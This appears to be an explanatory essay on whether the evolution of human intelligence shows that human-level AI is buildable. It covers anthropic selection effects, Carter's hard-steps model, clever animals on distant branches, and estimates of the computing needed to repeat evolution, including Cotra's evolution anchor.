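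### The observation selection effect

Step 2 reasons that because intelligence evolved, it probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. Shulman thinks this kind of inference is sensible for sonar, which bats and dolphins evolved, but suspect for intelligence. If sonar were nearly impossible to evolve, people would probably find themselves on a planet without it, and they could notice that it was missing, but nobody could notice that their planet lacked intelligent life.

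This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can gather evidence only where observers exist. A reporter who interviews only lottery winners will find that they all bought winning tickets, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million. To estimate the odds, she would need to know something about the losers or about how the lottery works.

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains. Most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence. By comparison, there are probably no more than about 10^24 stars within range of our telescopes.

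In either scenario, every civilisation that looks into its origins finds that evolution produced intelligent life on its planet, whether that planet is typical or the luckiest in existence. This finding therefore doesn't help distinguish between the two scenarios.

The luck could also be hard to see. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a mind with two parts, an easy one that ordinary natural selection can improve and a hard one that contains most of the complexity. The hard part appears suddenly, by luck, and replaces a cruder mechanism that did a similar job. Natural selection then keeps improving the mind as before. If human minds evolved this way, much of their history would look like steady progress, and engineers might be able to copy the easy part but not the hard one.

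### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you know all of this. The two rules give different answers to how likely it is that the coin landed tails.

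Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group to which you compare yourself. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because either way everyone in the game is in your position. Suppose you then learn that your room is one of the first ten. This was certain under heads but had a 1% chance under tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

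Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. You multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers who would be in your exact situation, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it puts a hundred times as many people in your position. Once you learn that your room is one of the first ten, the two are equally likely, since ten people would be in that position either way.

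Shulman motivates SIA with the example of a radio show. The presenter tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, and nobody disputes this. Under SIA, you reason from your existence as you would from getting the call. A critic can reply that you could find out that you hadn't been called, but never that you didn't exist.

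### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on either one in ten planets with life (the easy hypothesis) or one in a million (the hard hypothesis), and that a forecaster initially considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that the universe contains 10^18 planets with life, and that all civilisations are about the same size and see much the same things. The easy hypothesis then implies 10^17 civilisations and the hard one 10^12.

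Under SIA, the forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the number of observers in her situation that it implies. The easy hypothesis implies 100,000 times as many as the hard one, so it becomes 100,000 times as likely, and its probability rises from 50% to 99.999%. Even a starting probability of 1% would rise to 99.9%.

Under SSA, the probability stays at 50%. Both hypotheses imply plenty of civilisations, and under both, every civilisation finds that its own planet succeeded. The forecaster was certain to observe this either way, so it gives her no reason to change her estimate.

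Under SSA, the result depends on the size of the universe. In a small universe, the hard hypothesis would probably mean that nobody existed, so the fact that anyone exists counts against it. The table shows how many times more likely the easy hypothesis becomes, compared with the hard one, under each rule.

| Planets with life | Chance that any civilisation exists, if easy | The same chance, if hard | Gain for easy under SSA | Gain for easy under SIA |
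|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 | 100,000 |

For the extreme Hard Intelligence scenario, SSA becomes neutral only if the universe has something like 10^1000 planets with life, which would make it vastly larger than the part we can see. Nobody can rule out a universe that large, since cosmologists take seriously the possibility that space is infinite. But if the universe is smaller, the selection effect does not stop human evolution from counting as evidence against a hypothesis this extreme.

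### Objections to each rule

The main objection to SIA is that it produces enormous confidence from almost no evidence. The standard example, from Bostrom's earlier work, is the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the theories of the universe to two that are equally well supported. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them it is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Most people think the physicists should run the experiment.

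Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar case about evolution. Suppose that all the ordinary evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as Non-hard Intelligence. SIA would outweigh that evidence by a factor of about 10^976, and someone who followed SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. SIA also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, it certainly does. Some defenders of SIA accept these consequences, so they can rely on step 2.

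SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, and these are not always the hypotheses on which intelligence evolves most easily. We see no aliens, but if civilisations were common and spread easily between the stars, one would probably have reached Earth before humans evolved. SIA therefore favours explanations on which many civilisations arise but do not spread, perhaps because interstellar travel is practically impossible or because civilisations nearly always destroy themselves first. So a forecaster who uses SIA to become more confident that the software can be built may also have to worry more about disaster.

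The rule also makes it much more likely that we are living in a computer simulation, since advanced civilisations could simulate far more observers like us than ever evolved. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would itself be evidence that AI is feasible. But a few civilisations might use most of the available computing resources, and making intelligence even easier to evolve would then add few observers. They conclude that under SIA intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, though not nearly as rarely as in Hard Intelligence.

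SSA's main weakness is that its results depend on the choice of reference class, and nobody has found an agreed way to make that choice. In the coin toss, learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms raises the probability of heads to 99% if your reference class includes everyone in the game. If it includes only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability stays at 50%.

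The choice of reference class matters just as much for evolution. Above, SSA gave the easy hypothesis no advantage because the reference class contained only members of civilisations. If the class instead contained every animal on every living planet, and animals vastly outnumbered people everywhere, a random member would be about 100,000 times as likely to belong to a civilisation under the easy hypothesis as under the hard one. SSA would then give the same answer as SIA.

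SSA can also lead to strange conclusions about the future. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, uses an extended form of it that gives larger minds more weight. Without this weighting, being human would be surprising, because animals vastly outnumber people. With it, any vast artificial minds in the future would carry most of the weight, so our being human becomes evidence against such minds ever existing. Strong AI need not be superintelligent, so the argument does not cover every form of it, but it shows that SSA can appear to support strong conclusions that depend on what one chooses to sample and how one weights it.

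### What Shulman and Bostrom conclude

Shulman and Bostrom judge that the selection effect doesn't severely weaken the evolutionary argument. Under SIA, the objection disappears almost entirely. Under SSA, they consider it moderately weakened. The evidence there is mixed, and the known facts are still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But besides our own existence, those facts include the dates of the major evolutionary changes and the intelligence of animals only distantly related to us. The selection effect doesn't guarantee that we would observe all of them.

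Such facts can raise confidence that intelligence was easy to evolve without proving it. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to easy evolution and 10% to each of five ways in which evolution might have been hard. Evidence then rules out two of the five and fits everything else equally well. That leaves 30 points for hard evolution and 50 for easy evolution, so the probability of easy evolution rises to about 63%. Shulman and Bostrom think the known facts rule out many of the ways in which evolution might have been hard, and that the evolutionary argument "should still increase our credence in the feasibility of human-level AI".

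Because of the selection effect, the bare fact that humans evolved provides little or no evidence about AI, if SSA is the right rule, the reference class contains only civilisations and the universe is big enough. The evolutionary record as a whole provides more, but Shulman acknowledges in his slides that under SSA the evidence is not overwhelming and the conclusion depends on what a person believed beforehand. Somebody who began with good reasons to think that intelligence is very hard to evolve could look at the same record and still think so.

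Even certainty about step 2 would leave some doubt about the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers have a 95% chance of eventually finding it if intelligence was not hard to evolve and a 70% chance if it was. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely should put the overall chance at 82.5%. If she accepted SIA and concluded that intelligence was almost certainly not hard to evolve, she should raise this to nearly 95%. The remaining 5% comes from her doubts about engineers, which no rule for reasoning about observers on other planets can remove.

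### Possible in principle and findable in practice

The selection effect does not weaken the claim that general intelligence is possible in principle, because a single example proves that claim, however lucky the example was. If human brains work by ordinary physical processes, then a physical system can have general intelligence, even if general intelligence evolved only on Earth.

Chalmers relies on this in a second argument, about copying the brain. The brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. If people learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the result will be AI. Somebody could reply that the mind has non-physical parts that affect behaviour and that nobody can reproduce. Chalmers sees little evidence for that but does not consider the matter entirely settled. He adds that the machine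 need not be an ordinary computer. If brains turned out to depend on unusual physical processes, engineers might be able to build those processes into an artificial system.

Knowing that a design exists doesn't mean engineers can find it. An open safe shows that some combination works, but someone facing a locked safe of the same kind might try numbers for the rest of her life without success. If Hard Intelligence is true, programmers who try to design a mind from scratch could be in the same position.

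Unlike evolution, engineers would have existing brains to learn from. There are more than eight billion human brains in the world, along with many animal brains that are easier to study, and neuroscientists can examine how they work. Engineers who copied a brain, or learned its main principles by studying one, would not have to repeat evolution's search. Even if the odds against that search succeeding were 10^1000 to one, engineers could not infer from them how hard a brain is to copy.

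## What do the timing of evolution and the minds of animals add?

Because of the selection effect, we were bound to find that intelligence had evolved on our own line of descent, however unlikely that was. The selection effect didn't determine when it evolved or whether distantly related animals would also be clever, so both facts are evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. They also help to show where the difficulty lay, which matters because someone writing software doesn't have to reinvent the living cell.

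### Carter's hard steps

Earth's oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago, and in roughly 1.1 billion years the brightening Sun will make the planet too hot for complex life. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through this habitable period. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that this is a strange coincidence, because a star's lifetime depends on how fast it burns hydrogen, while the time evolution needs to produce intelligence depends on biology. Either could easily have been thousands of times longer than the other.

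If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to live on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. If so, most planets like Earth never produce it, and the few that do must produce it while they are still habitable.

Brandon Carter suggested that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps, each so improbable that its expected waiting time is longer than the habitable life of the planet. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares this to throwing a die, where two sixes in a row are likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

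A very improbable event is about equally likely to happen in any year. If we know only that it happened during some period, every date in that period is equally likely. The dates of n hard steps are therefore like n points dropped at random on a line of length T, the habitable period. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces. On average the pieces are equally long, so each has an expected length of

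T/(n + 1)

The last piece is the time between the final hard step and the end of habitability, T. By the same reasoning, if all n steps are finished by T, the chance that they are finished by an earlier time t is (t/T)^n.

For Earth, T is about 5.5 billion years and the time left is about 1.1 billion. Setting 5.5/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 4. Other values of n also fit, though some fit badly.

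| Hard steps | Expected time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.001% |

With dozens of hard steps, evolution would almost always finish just before the deadline, so we can rule out numbers that large. A single hard step is harder to exclude, since evolution would then finish with 1.1 billion years or less remaining about 20% of the time. Carter first estimated one or two steps because he assumed Earth would stay habitable for about ten billion years, of which half had passed. When climate models reduced the remaining time to about one billion years, he raised his estimate to five, or six if life began on Mars.

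Carter's candidates are the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria (about 3.5 billion years ago), cells with a nucleus (1.8 to 2.5 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion), large animals (0.6 billion) and human civilisation. The gaps between them are fairly even, as the model predicts. But he warns that chance alone would scatter the dates by at least as much as the average gap, so the fit is only weak evidence for his list.

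The timing also shows very little about how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The three hardest locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare runs where all five open in time, these three each take about the same time, 12 to 20 minutes. A lock that normally took a million years would also take about that long in a successful run.

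If Earth had four hard steps with an expected wait of 50 billion years each, about one similar planet in 180,000 would complete them all in time. If each wait were 500 billion years, about one in 1.7 billion would. In either case, the inhabitants of the successful planets would find that the steps had happened at much the same dates.

### How rare intelligence might be

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues assumed a set number of evolutionary steps and used the date of each to estimate its expected waiting time. They corrected for the fact that observers find themselves only on planets where intelligent life evolved. To avoid assuming even roughly how long a step takes, they allowed any expected wait from a few minutes to ten billion billion years and gave every tenfold range the same starting probability.

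One version of their model has three steps: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, and human intelligence. Without any dates, it gave a 27% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Including the dates reduced that probability to 0.2%. It also raised the probability that the chance is below one in 10^24 from 16% to 70%. If the chance is that low, we are probably alone in the observable universe.

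The conclusion that intelligence is uncommon doesn't depend much on the longest expected wait the researchers allowed. They would have had to rule out waits above about 40 billion years to leave even a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 10% chance of evolving intelligence. They consider it unreasonable to rule those waits out when biologists know so little about how these steps happened. The stronger conclusion, that we may be alone, depends heavily on the longest wait allowed, because the dates fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a trillion trillion.

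Finding a second, independent origin of life would change the result, since the selection effect guarantees only the one that led to us. Multicellular life seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so it cannot be astronomically improbable. The result would also change under the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours hypotheses in which more observers exist.

### Did evolution have to wait for oxygen?

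Geologists know that Earth wasn't equally suitable for every step throughout its habitable life, although the hard-steps model treats it as if it were. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that no step was improbable and that each happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

Oxygen is the main example of a condition that may have delayed evolution. People cannot live permanently with much less than 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and fires need about 88% to burn in the open. The atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. Cells with a nucleus need far less oxygen, but they probably could not have appeared until about 2.2 billion years ago. If evolution was repeatedly delayed until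 conditions changed, our late arrival does not show that it needed luck.

Mills and colleagues must also explain why each proposed hard step seems to have happened only once. They suggest that other lineages may have taken the same step and then died out, leaving no recognisable trace. Algae and plants descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought that such a capture had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that they had captured a bacterium.

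The first lineage to take an evolutionary step may also prevent others from taking it, so a step that happened only once might have been easy. Early photosynthetic bacteria could have outcompeted any rivals that were starting to produce oxygen, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life began.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to the reassessment, Hanson grants that any single step might have been delayed until the environment allowed it. But he objects that this explains neither the even spacing of the steps nor why the gaps between them are similar to the time Earth has left. Without hard steps, he thinks, that similarity would be a remarkable coincidence. Carter had also considered oxygen, and argued that it doesn't remove the need for luck, because living things produced it. If photosynthesis was a hard step, the rise of oxygen itself depended on luck.

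Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the idea by making the last steps in their model impossible until there was enough oxygen. Shorter waits became more likely, but the probability that intelligence had less than one chance in a trillion of evolving was still above 60%. Like the main result, this test depends on their starting assumptions, so it cannot settle the disagreement. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted hard steps. They propose looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets, because oxygen should be common there if their explanation is right.

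The disagreement matters less for AI than for the search for aliens. If Mills and colleagues are right, evolution depended more on time and oxygen than on luck, and intelligence was probably not very hard to evolve. If Carter is right, evolution depended on several unlikely steps, but most of his candidates for those steps came before the first brain.

### How many hard steps could be recent?

The model also limits how many hard steps can fall within a short period. Suppose there were four and the last has only just happened. The other three could have happened at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 3 × 6/4,400, or one in 240. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period very probably contained at most one hard step. Turning an ape's brain into a human one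 may therefore have taken one extremely lucky change, but not a long series of them.

The limit is much weaker over longer periods. Under the same assumptions, there is about a one-in-three chance that another hard step happened in the last 560 million years, when nearly all of the evolution of complex brains took place.

The model can also miss some kinds of luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets and that the first design to appear keeps out any other. If only one design in a million can eventually support human-level intelligence, nearly every planet gets stuck with one that can't. The lucky planet would show no long delay, because its luck lay in which design came first.

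### Clever animals on separate branches

Animals provide some of the evidence that timing does not. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and the use of tools.

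The ancestors of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and deceive other birds that might steal their food. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors. According to one review, they are comparable to the great apes.

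Octopuses and humans evolved intelligence separately, an example of convergent evolution. The selection effect can explain why our own lineage got lucky, but we would exist whether or not octopuses were clever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planet with a civilisation has a 90% chance of also having clever animals on a distant evolutionary branch if such cleverness is easy to evolve from a simple nervous system, and a 1% chance if it is hard. Finding clever octopuses would then multiply the odds of the easy hypothesis over the hard one by 90.

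The more distantly an intelligent animal is related to us, the better the evidence that intelligence can evolve without rare luck. Elephants and humans both inherited a mammal's brain, so any luck in producing that brain would have helped both. Octopuses and humans inherited much less from their common ancestor, but possibly still something important. Eyes evolved separately perhaps 40 times, yet all animals with eyes use light-sensitive proteins of the same family, inherited from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some equally obscure inheritance may have made large brains possible.

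All these animals also evolved on the same planet, so if Earth's geology or its position in the Solar System is unusually good for evolving intelligence, every lineage benefited. But this kind of luck is unlikely to matter to programmers, because they don't have to recreate those planetary conditions to build AI.

### Three explanations that remain

In his slides on evolution and AI, Shulman describes three possibilities consistent with the existence of clever animals: human-level intelligence is also fairly easy to evolve, the last stretch from animal to human intelligence is hard, or the common ancestor had an unusually promising nervous system.

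Human-level intelligence could be easy to evolve even though only one species has it, because the first species to evolve it would usually be alone. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 200,000 years, far less time than most animals would need to catch up, and we have taken over the habitats in which a rival might have evolved. Neanderthals came close, and our species may have driven them to extinction. This weakens the biologist Ernst Mayr's argument that intelligence is improbable because only humans developed it, out of about 50 billion species that have lived on Earth.

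Mills and colleagues also cite a comparative study of animals that found early forms of every higher human mental ability in other species. Language may have developed from these through small improvements. Still, many kinds of clever animals have lived for tens of millions of years without producing a second civilisation, so the step from clever animals to civilisation is probably not very quick, even if it needs no extraordinary luck.

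The brains of crows and octopuses may use methods that work well up to a point but can't be extended to human-level thought, in which case strong AI would be hard to build. Shulman and Bostrom compare these animals' minds to chess programs, which beat the best human players but are hard to adapt to other tasks.

The most likely obstacle in that stretch is language. People can combine two words into a unit, combine that unit with another, and continue without limit, and some linguists think this ability arose suddenly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider whether it needed a particular combination of genetic changes that were useless separately. If there were 40 such changes, each as likely to be absent as present, only about one combination in a trillion would work. Other researchers think language evolved gradually under natural selection, as eyes did. In 1983 Carter named only two candidates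 for hard steps, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language.

The remaining possibility is that the luck came much earlier. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, so the octopus can't help us judge how hard they were to evolve. The wormlike ancestor we share with the octopus wasn't clever, but its neurons may have been connected in a way that happened to work well in much larger brains. Its descendants would then have become clever fairly easily on several branches, while the animals on most other planets stayed simple.

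### Which difficulties matter for software?

Most of the proposed hard steps have nothing to do with software. Evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce the first living cell, the nucleus or sexual reproduction, but programmers need none of these because they already have computers. If all the luck came before the first neuron, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could be right that intelligent life is extremely rare in the universe, and strong AI could still be fairly easy to build.

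If evolution needed luck to design brains, that would matter for AI, because engineers might have to find the same design or another that works as well. The table shows how evidence from animals might change a forecaster's view of whether evolution needed luck and, if so, where. The starting probabilities are invented, and the update uses the 90% and 1% from the octopus example.

| Where brain design needed extraordinary luck | Before considering animals | After |
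|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40% | 57% |
| The first nervous systems | 15% | 21% |
| From simple nervous systems to clever animals | 30% | 0.5% |
| From clever animals to humans | 15% | 21% |

The evidence almost rules out one kind of luck, but it makes the other two more likely than before. With the same invented chances of engineers succeeding (95% without extraordinary luck in evolution, 70% with it), the forecaster's overall estimate rises from 80% to 84%. The gain is modest because animals provide no evidence against luck in the first neurons or in the last stretch to human intelligence.

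A hard step in the last stretch of evolution before humans would trouble engineers more than one in the first nervous systems. A design that arose in the first nervous systems probably survives in worms, flies and mice, whose brains researchers can dissect and record from. If it appeared only in the last stretch, humans are the only living species that has it, and researchers can do far fewer experiments on people. Shulman suggests that if the last stretch was easy, engineers who had built a machine as clever as a mouse or a chimpanzee might get little warning before one reached human level.

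## How much computing would it take to repeat evolution?

Engineers might get computers to search for a mind even if they could neither design one nor learn how the brain works. A genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, creates a population of candidate programs, tests them all, copies the best with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats. Nobody has to understand why the best programs work. In what Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers can evolve human-level intelligence in software if intelligence was not hard to evolve and computers become fast enough to match all the selection in our ancestors' past.

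If this argument worked, it would nearly rule out the software being out of reach forever, because success would require only fast enough computers.

### Counting the neurons

A genetic algorithm usually uses most of its computing to test candidates, and to test how clever a brain is, a computer has to run it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons instead of animals. There are about 10^19 insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, the total would be 10^24. This estimate is generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the total, because there were fewer than ten million of us before farming.

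They allowed a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and ignored all earlier evolution because programmers do not need living cells. But the computer scientist Eric Baum argues that some of that earlier evolution was relevant to AI, because the way genomes are organised helps selection find good designs. If he is right, programmers would have to supply something similar.

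To fit a billion years into one, a computer must run a billion times faster than life. It must therefore do the work of 10^25 × 10^9, or 10^34, neurons at once:

speed needed = 10^34 × (operations per second to simulate one neuron)

The computing needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each cell into many compartments can multiply that by another 10,000, while treating groups of neurons as single units could reduce the requirement to about one operation per second per neuron. Repeating evolution would then take a computer running at between 10^34 and 10^44 FLOPS.

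Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end looks like a slip for 10^34, since 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second. Using 10^34 makes their claim that a century of progress would not be enough safer. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, the fastest computer a century later would almost reach 10^31 FLOPS, but it would be a thousand times too slow for 10^34.

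### The evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of transformative AI, which she defined as software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She used several facts about biology to guess how much computing it would take to train such a system, and called each guess an anchor. Her evolution anchor is the total computing done by animal brains since neurons first evolved.

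She assumed the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does the equivalent of 10^4 operations per second. She put the average population at 10^21 animals and the time since the first neurons at 10^16 seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of her forecast, gives this figure as 10^45, which doesn't match her inputs.

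The lowest case in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, 10^34 FLOPS for a year, comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. This agrees with Cotra's estimate partly by luck, because two differences in their assumptions cancel out. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra was assuming about a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom did and about thirty times as much computing for each.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Companies often keep these figures secret, so newer models may have used more. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is about 200 trillion times as much, or 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. The table shows the gap for each kind of neuron and how long it would take to close if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold each year, as they have since 2020.

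| Neuron model | Operations per second for each neuron | Total FLOP | Gap in orders of magnitude | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 | 3 × 10^41 | 15 | 21 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 | 18 | 25 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 | 21 | 30 |
| Many compartments | 10 billion | 3 × 10^51 | 25 | 35 |

### Could computing grow that much?

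Growth cannot continue at that rate for twenty-one years. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Most of the rest has come from buying more chips. The world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. An H100 does roughly 10^15 operations per second, so all of them together would need about 160 billion years to perform 10^41 operations, more than ten times the age of the universe.

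Energy is an even harder limit. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and at that efficiency 10^41 operations would use as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in 17,000 years. Better chips would help, but physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* assumes, following the forecaster Ege Erdil, that each operation erases 100 to 1,000 bits. On that assumption, even chips operating at the Landauer limit would need 50 to 500 times as much energy as humanity now uses in a year. Only reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could escape this limit.

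Limits on spending lead to a similar conclusion. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold, and that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's output on a training run. Suppose that Grok 4's run cost half a billion dollars. Then 1% of American output, about $300 billion, would buy 600 times as much computing at the same prices. After a millionfold fall in prices, it would buy 3 × 10^35 FLOP, still 300,000 times too little to repeat evolution. Cotra also expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement to about 10^36 FLOP by 2100, which would almost close the gap, though engineers would then be improving on evolution as well as repeating it.

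### Why the estimate may be far too high

Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. A cleverer animal often needs more food and takes longer to grow up, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection also acted on other traits, such as those involved in the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. The same fatal mutations kept recurring, and evolution could get stuck on a design that no small change would improve, even when a very different design would have been much better.

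Engineers could avoid much of this waste. They could select only for intelligence, using tests that gradually get harder, and step in when progress stalled. They could also stop a test early, since it may take far less computing to judge a candidate than to simulate its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" and see no good way to narrow that down.

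The size of the assumed reduction matters more than anything in the neuron count. Cutting Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by five orders of magnitude leaves 10^36, or two billion times Grok 4's training run. Cutting it by ten leaves 10^31, which is only 20,000 times that run and about six years away at the recent rate of growth. Cutting it by 25 leaves 10^16, which one H100 could do in ten seconds. No one has evolved a human-level mind with so little computing, so if reductions that large are possible, no one yet knows how to achieve them.

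Other estimates start from energy. Erdil treated the whole Earth as a computer powered by sunlight. He calculated how many bits it could erase at the theoretical limit, then reduced the figure sharply because most sunlight does nothing for evolution and living things fall far short of the limit. He arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rate at which a human body or brain turns energy into computing, and got 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40. They present these as upper limits, because most living things probably process information less efficiently than people do. But they point out that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself did, in which case Earth's energy supply doesn't limit how much computing a simulation would need.

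### Why it may be far too low

Neurons respond to what an animal sees, smells and touches, so a computer would have to simulate the animal's surroundings as well. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra's estimate leaves this out. Similarly, a program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player.

Simulating the animals' surroundings could add almost any amount of computing. Running the computer game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible beside the 10^41 FLOP for the neurons. But a single game would not be enough for 10^21 animals. If each nematode's surroundings took as much computing as one game, they would need 50 million times as much as its neurons. One blogger, whose work Ahuja and Schmidt review, assumed that the simulation would have to include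 every atom and arrived at 10^60 FLOP. He allowed only one operation per second for each atom, which is probably far too few.

The most extreme estimates assume that the best place to evolve intelligence is a copy of nature. Selection in a simpler world, built to reward abstract reasoning, might work much better. Evolving physical robots would avoid the need to simulate a realistic world, but nobody can speed up the real one, and Shulman and Bostrom think the process might take millions of years.

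The range of possible designs is another difficulty. According to the critic Jennifer Lin, evolution searched a much larger variety of brains than researchers do with today's neural networks, including brains whose wiring changes during an animal's life. A genetic algorithm can find only designs that its programmers have allowed for. If they leave out a feature that intelligence needs, the search will fail however much computing it uses.

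Human-level intelligence may also have evolved by luck, and the selection effect would prevent us from noticing. If only one in a million planets with simple nervous systems produces human-level intelligence, engineers should expect to repeat the process about a million times, which raises the computing required from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP.

One long run could take much less computing than many separate ones, and a simulation, unlike a planet, has no deadline. If success requires n hard steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly with the nth power of the time available, as long as the chance is small. With six hard steps, doubling the length of a run multiplies the chance by 2^6, or 64. If the chance on a planet like Earth is one in 10^20, a run would need to be only about 2,000 times as long as Earth's, since 2,000^6 is roughly 10^20. With three hard steps, it would need to be about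 five million times as long. Erdil combined a model of hard steps with the advantage of longer runs and concluded that luck adds at most about six orders of magnitude to the computing needed. It would add none if the luck came before the first neurons, because the simulation starts after that.

### Cheaper ways to the same result

Even if nobody ever has enough computing power to repeat evolution, methods that need less may still work. The evolution anchor is at best a rough upper limit on the computing needed to build intelligence, and Cotra gave it a weight of only 10%. Her other anchors are much lower. The table gives the middle of each estimate, as summarised by Epoch AI, assuming the algorithms of 2020.

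| What the estimate assumes | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's run | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine learns about as efficiently as a growing child | 10^28 | 20 times | 5% |
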